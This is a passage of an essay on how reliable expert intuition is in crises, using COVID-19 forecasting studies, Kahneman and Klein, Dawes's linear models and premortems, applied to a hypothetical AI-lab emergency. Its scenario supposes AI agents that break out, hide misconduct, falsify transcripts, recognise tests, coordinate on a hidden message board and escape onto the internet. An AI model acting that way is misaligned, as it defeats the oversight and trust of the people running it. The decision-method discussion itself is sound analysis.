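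Both kinds of change can also happen at once. The same article cites a review of 23 meta-analyses, which found that in about a third of cases, error rates varied with how common the disease was. The false-alarm rate rose by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each point increase in the disease's prevalence. If the training alarm behaved like this, a rise in faulty runs from 1% to 30% would push its false-alarm rate from 5% to between 8% and 20%. A flagged run would then have a 66% to 83% chance of being faulty, instead of 89%.

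People in a crisis may be unable to tell whether the cases have changed or the judgment has become less reliable. When COVID-19 reached the United States, many hospitals were using a sepsis model from the software company Epic. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, found that it flagged 9% of patients a day three weeks before a hospital's first COVID-19 case and 21% three weeks after. More patients may really have had sepsis, because hospitals had cancelled planned operations and the remaining patients were sicker. Or COVID-19 may have produced the signs that the model associates with sepsis. The researchers did not check how many alerts were right, so either explanation is possible. The University of Michigan paused the alerts after its nurses said there were too many.

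The training alarm may flag more runs because faults have spread or because the alarm has deteriorated. If faults spread from 1% to 30% of runs, the share it flags rises from 6% to about 30%. The share would rise by the same amount if faults stayed at 1% and the false-alarm rate rose to 30%, but then only 3% of flagged runs would be faulty. Investigating 20 flagged runs chosen at random would usually show which had happened. About 18 would be faulty if faults had spread, and probably one or none if the alarm had deteriorated. This works only where an investigation gives a clear answer quickly, as it often does for a software fault but may not for a model that hides its misconduct.

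### When the prediction changes the outcome

People who hear a forecast that an epidemic will grow may stay at home, which slows its growth. *A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics* calls this reflexive prediction. A weather forecast, by contrast, has no measurable effect on the weather.

Suppose a data leak has an 80% chance of happening if nobody acts, and staff take more precautions the more likely an expert says it is. If p is the chance that the expert announces, the chance of a leak might become:

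chance of a leak = 0.80 × (1 − 0.75 × p)

An expert who announces an 80% chance brings the chance down to 32% and looks alarmist. Only an announcement of 50% matches the chance that results from it. Experts who learn from such results will come to announce 50%, and they will then underestimate the danger when nobody responds.

Asking for a separate forecast for each possible response can reduce this problem. McAndrew and Reich (2022), in *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, surveyed specialists in modelling infectious disease every week from February to May 2020. They asked how many daily cases Georgia, Texas and Washington would have a few weeks later under looser restrictions and under tighter ones. For Georgia, the specialists' combined forecasts were 1,044 daily cases under looser restrictions and 487 under tighter ones. Across the three states,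 the forecasts for the policy closer to what happened were off by 5% to 23%, and the others by 54% to 76%.

The study covered only three states, and the researchers had to decide afterwards which scenario each state had come closer to. Washington, for instance, reopened only 25 of its 39 counties. Still, the leaders of an AI company could ask their policy staff for the same kind of paired forecast, such as the chance of a subpoena if the company discloses an incident today and the chance if it waits a week. They could later check only the forecast for the option they chose.

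Most component judgments in an AI crisis are exposed to more than one of these changes, so the table lists the main ones.

| Component judgment | Main exposure | How it could arise |
|---|---|---|
| Is the run healthy? | Base-rate shift, changed cue | Hurried changes cause more faults, or a new method makes healthy runs look faulty |
| Who is responsible for the breach? | Base-rate shift | After one attack by AI agents, they are likelier suspects in the next |
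| What can the model do? | Changed cue | A new method produces more ability from the same computing power |
| Will the fix work? | Changed cue, reactive outcome | Agents look for ways around the repair |
| What does the test result show? | Base-rate shift, reactive outcome | Cheating becomes more common, or the model recognises the test |
| How will the model behave next? | Changed cue, reactive outcome | Habits differ between versions, or the model reacts to monitoring |
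| Will rivals also slow down? | Reactive outcome | Rivals respond to the company's own announcement |
| What will governments do? | Base-rate shift, reactive outcome | Officials intervene more often after an incident, and respond to how the company discloses it |

Judgments about who is responsible for a breach are the least likely to change the facts they are about. A guess about who broke in last week can't change who did it, though a culprit who learns of the suspicion may destroy evidence.

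### Experts at the start of COVID-19

The early COVID-19 pandemic combined all these difficulties. The disease was new, the number of confirmed cases depended on how many tests a country could run, and people changed their behaviour in response to warnings. Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021), in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, surveyed 140 British experts and 2,086 British laypeople, nearly all of them between April 7 and 12, 2020. The experts were mostly statisticians, mathematical modellers, clinicians and epidemiologists. Most of them presumably answered without running a model, so the survey comes fairly close to testing intuition.

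Each person made four year-end forecasts and, for each, gave a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer.

| | Outcome | Experts' median | Laypeople's median | Experts whose range held the outcome | Laypeople whose range held the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 36% | 10% |
| UK infections | 6.4 million | 4 million | 250,000 | 40% | 8% |
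| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.6 | 10 | 50 | 42% | 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 40 | 57% | 20% |

The experts' forecasts were closer than the laypeople's on all four questions, so some of their knowledge was still useful in the crisis. They also did better than the quarter of laypeople who scored highest on a numeracy test. But the experts were much too confident. On average, fewer than two of an expert's four ranges contained the outcome, when three should have.

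The experts did best on the UK fatality rate, perhaps because they knew of early published estimates. They were most overconfident about the number of deaths, which also depended on what the government and the public would do. This is consistent with outcomes being harder to predict when they depend on how people react, but four related questions are too few to establish it. Only the death count is an official figure; Recchia and colleagues had to calculate the other outcomes from later estimates. They also asked the experts for a single best guess before asking for a range, which tends to make ranges too narrow.

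Nobody had scored the same experts in an ordinary flu season, so the survey can't show how much accuracy they lost. *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier study that comes closer. People beat computer models at forecasting two American flu seasons but did slightly worse than models on an outbreak of chikungunya, a disease largely new to the Americas. This comparison covers only one unfamiliar disease.

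### Did feedback during the pandemic help?

Each week during the crisis, McAndrew and Reich asked an average of about 19 specialists to forecast how many confirmed cases the United States would have at the end of that week. In the first four surveys, their combined forecast was 51% too low on average. They began receiving weekly feedback on March 9, and in the next nine surveys the average error was 2.5%.

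Some of this improvement is probably real. The typical expert did worse than a deliberately unskilled forecast in each of the first five surveys and better in seven of the last eight. But the 2.5% is an average, so forecasts that were too high cancel out those that were too low. Recchia and colleagues note that in the fifth survey, a week after feedback began, the specialists' combined 80% range for cases by March 22 was about 7,000 to 24,000, and the outcome was 33,404. Forecasting also became easier once cases stopped doubling every few days, and the researchers changed the question format in April. Without a group that received no feedback, nobody can say how much of the improvement was due to feedback.

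Later evidence is mixed. Bosse and colleagues collected weekly forecasts for Germany and Poland from October 2020 to March 2021, and from late November they published the forecasters' past scores. The combined human forecast had an error score 11% lower than a combination of computer models for cases two weeks ahead, but 26% higher for deaths. The human forecasters were still overconfident, but they may not have had enough practice to improve. Most dropped out after one submission, and the only two who took part every week were among the researchers.

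Long practice did not prepare COVID-19 forecasters for each new wave. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, evaluated about 9.7 million forecasts that research teams made over 73 weeks. The forecasts' 95% ranges should have contained the actual case count 95% of the time, but they did so less than 50% of the time during the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention stopped publishing the case forecasts in December 2021.

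The teams used computer models, so these results do not measure intuition directly. But the teams had seen the outcomes of their forecasts every week for more than a year, and their forecast ranges were still unreliable when the trend changed. *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response* reports that Australian forecasters also had continuing trouble predicting the timing of such changes. Feedback from one phase of an AI crisis may likewise be a poor guide to the next. A team that has learned how agents behave behind one set of barriers may have to relearn how they behave once they get through.

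### What carries over

Some relationships are physical or mathematical and hold in any crisis. A password found in an intruder's files either matches the stolen one or doesn't, however unusual the intruder. COVID-19 deaths followed infections after a delay that depended largely on the disease, which may be why computer models forecast deaths better than people did. People were better at forecasting new cases, which public behaviour affected more immediately.

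But even when a relationship stays the same in a crisis, an expert may not know enough about it. Heat weakens steel in every burning building, but Kahneman and Klein's firefighters in the damaged skyscraper have never learned how such a structure fails. They still know a great deal about how flames spread, so it may be reasonable to trust their intuitions about the flames but not about whether the floor will hold.

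Even outside disasters, weather forecasters have more trouble with hail than with rain, though both form under the same physical laws. Forecasters presumably see hail less often, and its cues may also be weaker. In an AI crisis, an engineer's knowledge of how software normally fails probably still applies to a crashed server, but much less to agents that are trying to stay hidden.

Experts may also notice that a situation is unfamiliar before they can explain why. Kahneman and Klein consider this a sign of real expertise, and mention physicians who realise that a case fits no familiar category and start deliberately searching for the diagnosis. These physicians notice something odd in the patient, which is easier than judging which of their own intuitions are sound. So when a veteran engineer says that a run looks strange, colleagues should take it seriously even if they doubt the engineer's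 explanation. But if only the base rate of real alarms has changed, each alarm looks the same as before, and the engineer may notice nothing until somebody counts how many recent alarms were real.

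## How should judgments of unequal reliability be combined in one decision?

A laboratory deciding whether to restart a training run must combine judgments that deserve very different amounts of trust. An experienced engineer may see at a glance what went wrong in a transcript, while nobody on the staff can predict how the White House will respond. If the leaders discuss everything at once and go with their overall impression, a confident guess about the White House can count for as much as the engineer's reading. They can instead use intuition only for the questions where it is reliable, and answer the rest in other ways before anyone forms an overall view.

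### Delaying the overall judgment

Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony proposed a procedure of this kind, the Mediating Assessments Protocol (MAP), in their 2019 MIT Sloan Management Review article *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*. Decision-makers first list the handful of questions the decision depends on. People then assess each question on its own evidence, without hearing one another's views or letting the other questions influence them. Nobody discusses the decision as a whole until all the assessments are in, unless someone finds a single fact that settles it, such as accounting fraud at a company the board wants to buy.

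In a crisis, security engineers might rate the repair, evaluators the test results, and policy staff the likely response from officials. Each would write down how strongly their evidence supports or weighs against a restart, leaving aside how important their topic is. Questions that could rule out a restart come first, because the policy staff's rating hardly matters if the repair doesn't work at all.

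The idea comes from job interviews, where interviewers form an impression quickly, ask questions that confirm it and are slow to change it. In the Israeli army in 1956, Kahneman found that interviewers' overall ratings predicted recruits' performance poorly. He replaced them with separate scores for six traits, including sense of duty, sociability and punctuality. A simple average of the six scores predicted performance better than the old ratings. Interviewers' intuitive predictions were also useful when made after scoring the traits, and combining them with the average worked best. Kahneman later said in a Washington Post interview, carried by the NZ Herald, that an essential purpose of MAP is "to delay intuition".

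There is little direct evidence that MAP improves decisions, and controlled tests of the whole procedure are hard to find. Dozens of studies favour structured job interviews, but for strategic decisions the MIT Sloan Management Review article offers only the early experience of one venture capital firm. The firm's members thought the procedure saved time and improved several investments, but the article says measurable effects will take years to assess. In Conversable Economist's *Interview with Daniel Kahneman Noise and Decision Making* (2022), Kahneman argues by analogy, comparing options to job candidates and saying "we expect" the same advantages.

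One experiment suggests that the order of judgments matters. In *Intuition First or Reflection Before Judgment?* (2026), consumers who rated a service overall before writing a review gave more polarised scores than those who wrote the review first. But a service has no correct rating, so the experiment cannot show which order is more accurate.

### Combining assessments with simple weights

In MAP's last step, leaders combine the assessments using their own judgment. Kahneman and his co-authors advise against giving each assessment a numerical weight, because executives dislike mechanical decisions and because the criteria may interact. But people are often poor at combining assessments. Psychologist Robyn Dawes's 1979 paper *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* compared human judges with several ways of adding up the same cues, measuring how well each correlated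 with the true outcome.

| What the judges predicted | Judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to other cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether patients were neurotic or psychotic | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same students' grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Professors' later ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
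| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | Not reported |

Equal weights beat the average judge every time. Even random weights did at least as well as the judges, as long as each cue counted in the right direction, so that a higher test score always helped an applicant. Fitted weights beat equal weights only for the psychiatric patients, where researchers had 861 cases. Dawes notes that fitting needs about 15 to 20 cases per cue to be worthwhile. No laboratory has had that many crises, so equal weights are more practical.

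Exact weights matter little because different weightings usually rank cases in a similar order. Suppose one score counts a test twice and an interview once, and another does the reverse. The two scores have a correlation of 0.80 even if the test and the interview are unrelated.

People still had to choose and record the cues that the formulas used. In a 1972 study that Dawes describes, doctors coded several features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and rated the overall severity of each case. Their ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a statistical model that combined the coded features did predict survival.

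Dawes also describes a dispute from 1974, when the Denver police wanted a new bullet and opponents said it would cause worse injuries. Both sides argued about particular bullets until two researchers, Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman, separated the question of what a bullet should do from the question of how well each bullet did it. Policymakers named three criteria: stopping an attacker, avoiding serious injury and protecting bystanders. Ballistics experts rated each bullet on all three, and the researchers weighted the ratings equally. The city adopted a bullet that was better at stopping attackers than the existing one and less likely to injure people. In the same way, engineers can judge whether a repair will hold without deciding how much a delay should count against it.

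Adding up scores makes sense when a strength can make up for a weakness, as good grades can make up for a poor test score. In a crisis it often can't. For example, judging Congress extremely well won't stop agents from escaping if the repair fails.

### When every judgment has to be right

Suppose a laboratory wants to repair its safeguards, finish a training run and release the model before a rival releases an equally good one. The plan works only if four judgments are right: that the run is healthy (a 0.90 chance), that the evaluators have understood the test results (0.70), that the repair will hold (0.60) and that the rival will not release first (0.55). The average of these chances is 0.69, which sounds promising. But if the judgments are independent, the chance that all four are right is:

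0.90 × 0.70 × 0.60 × 0.55 ≈ 0.21

| Change to the plan | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| None | 21% |
| Raise the best judgment from 0.90 to 1.00 | 23% |
| Raise the weakest from 0.55 to 0.65 | 25% |
| Raise the weakest from 0.55 to 0.75 | 28% |
| Stop depending on the weakest | 38% |

Raising one of the four chances by 0.10 raises their product by 0.10 times the product of the other three, so the gain is largest when the weakest judgment is improved. Another day spent confirming that the run is healthy would therefore do little good, even though the engineers who can confirm it may be the people whose advice the leaders trust most.

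It may be impossible to improve a forecast about a rival in the time available, but the laboratory can change the plan. It could release the model only to existing customers, who would want it even if the rival came first. This plan needs only the other three judgments to be right, and it has a 38% chance of working. Leaving aside the consequences of failure, it is the better choice if its success would be worth more than 55% as much as the success of the full release.

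The calculation changes if judgments tend to be wrong at the same time. Suppose the evaluators and the repair engineers both rely on the same transcripts, which agents may have falsified. If the evaluators are right whenever the engineers are, both are right 60% of the time instead of 42%, and the plan's chance of success rises from 21% to 30%. Shared errors make backups less reliable, however. If a laboratory needs only one of two safeguards to work, and each works 60% of the time, it is protected 84% of the time when they fail independently but only 60% when they always fail together.

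Experts can also share a bias in the chances they give. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) point out in *Judgmental Decomposition* that overestimating two factors by 20% each makes their product 44% too high. If optimism has added 0.10 to each of the four chances, the original plan will succeed only about 11% of the time.

### When splitting a question helps

Splitting a question can also make an estimate worse. MacGregor and Armstrong recruited 280 people through a university newspaper to estimate ten quantities. Some estimated each quantity directly, while others estimated its parts, which the researchers then multiplied.

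Six of the answers were in the millions or billions, and splitting the question into parts improved the estimates for five of them. Direct estimates of the number of car accidents in the United States each year were typically wrong by a factor of 93, compared with 1.9 for estimates built from parts. The other four answers were about 4,000 or less, and splitting made the estimates worse for three of them, though two of these differences could be due to chance. For the number of Argentines who moved to the United States each year, splitting raised the typical error from a factor of 5 to 47.

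People disagreed about the parts of the Argentine question as much as about the total, so multiplying the parts compounded their errors. MacGregor and Armstrong recommend splitting a question when the whole is hard to estimate, the parts are easier, and the errors in the parts are not strongly positively correlated. MacGregor's later review, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, also recommends splitting mainly for highly uncertain quantities.

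These experiments asked about facts from almanacs, not the chances of future events, but the same conditions probably matter in a crisis. Experts can more easily judge whether a repair will hold if they ask separately whether it closes the known escape route, which engineers can test within hours, and whether agents will find another. Splitting a forecast of the president's reaction into his mood, his advisers' opinions and the day's news may produce three guesses that are no more reliable than a single forecast.

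### What experts see in the whole situation

Klein and others who study experts at work have reasons to distrust this approach. A fire commander recognises a kind of fire rather than assessing separate facts about it. If the lieutenant in the burning kitchen had stopped to rate the heat and the water pressure separately, he might still have been in the house when the floor collapsed. The parts of a decision also affect each other. A repair that holds against one model may fail against a more capable one, so engineers cannot rate the repair without some idea of what the model can do.

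In an interview with McKinsey Quarterly, Klein adds that techniques for avoiding errors can hinder insight. He likes checklists for pilots but not for complex and ambiguous situations, where it takes expertise to judge whether a condition on the list has been met. Kahneman replies that people need checklists most in uncertain situations, because a checklist may keep them from becoming overconfident.

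Whether an expert needs to split a decision into parts depends largely on whether they have practised the whole decision. Klein's commanders had spent more than a decade fighting fires and learning from what happened. An incident responder who has disconnected hundreds of infected servers is in a similar position and doesn't need to split that decision up. But hardly anyone has repeatedly decided whether to restart a frontier model after a break-in, with a rival close behind and officials watching. A leader's immediate sense of such a situation cannot come from recognising it, and may come instead from the part the leader knows best or the most vivid part.

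Interactions between the parts are still a problem, but conditional questions can help. The engineers can rate the repair twice, first assuming that the model is no more capable than the last one and then assuming that it is more capable. They then have the information they need without hearing which outcome their colleagues expect.

The list of questions may also leave out the one that matters most. The people leading OpenAI's response did not know about the agents' message board before the July 7 restart, so they could not have listed a question about it. An experienced engineer's unease about the whole plan may be the only sign that a question is missing, and it is a good reason to look for that question.

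Splitting a decision into separate questions also takes time. OpenAI's responders have 30 minutes to establish that a severe alert is false, and Kahneman accepts that people under time pressure have to follow their intuition. A laboratory can save some of that time by listing the questions and choosing who will answer each one before a crisis begins.

### Choosing a method for each part

Once the questions are separate, each can have the method that suits it.

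| What is available | Method |
|---|---|
| Stable cues, long practice and quick, honest feedback | An experienced person's immediate reading |
| Weak but stable cues and many recorded cases | A formula or an AI forecaster |
| Few useful cues, but a record of similar events | The base rate, adjusted by several forecasters working separately |
| None of these | An action that the laboratory can reverse |

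Formulas and AI forecasters, such as NeuNeu for training runs, still need supervision. Kahneman and Klein warn that people become more passive and less vigilant when an algorithm is in charge. An AI forecaster can also follow a procedure much like MAP. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) instructs an AI agent to split a question into up to five parts. Other agents then forecast each part without knowing the main question, so they cannot adjust their answers to suit it.

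A group of forecasters is most useful when its members answer before they talk. In McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman gives the example of people making guesses about a jar of coins. The average guess becomes more accurate as more people guess independently, but if they hear one another, the first guess influences the rest. Even an arbitrary number can influence estimates. People estimate a higher average price for German cars after a question that mentions $100,000 than after one that mentions $30,000. Kahneman suggests that everyone write down their conclusions before the discussion, which takes a minute or two even in a crisis.

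When no method is reliable, choosing a reversible action can make the decision depend less on the unreliable judgment. Suppose a week's pause costs $10 million and would prevent a second break-in costing $200 million. The pause is worthwhile if the chance of a break-in without it is above 5%. If one expert puts that chance at 20% and another at 60%, the leaders don't need to know who is right, because both estimates are above 5%. This works only while the losses from pausing stay small. After two months, the laboratory may have lost a lead that it could not regain by restarting the run.

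### Imagining that the plan has failed

Klein and Kahneman disagree about checklists, but both recommend the premortem, a method Klein devised. A team describes its plan and then imagines the plan has ended in disaster. Everyone takes two minutes to write down all the reasons for the failure. A facilitator then goes around the table collecting the reasons, starting with the leader.

The premortem relies on a finding that people think of more criticisms when they are told that an outcome is certain. Doubts can look disloyal once an organisation has committed to a plan, but in a premortem people impress their colleagues by finding a problem nobody else has noticed. Kahneman and Klein value the method because it reduces overconfidence while drawing on what the experts know.

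Kahneman guesses that a premortem will rarely make a team abandon a plan but will usually lead to small improvements. Neither he nor Klein gives figures for how much it improves decisions, but it takes very little effort. Before a restart, the team could imagine that agents are back on the internet a day later and write down how the agents got there. If someone names a route that none of the assessments covered, the engineers can check it before the run begins.
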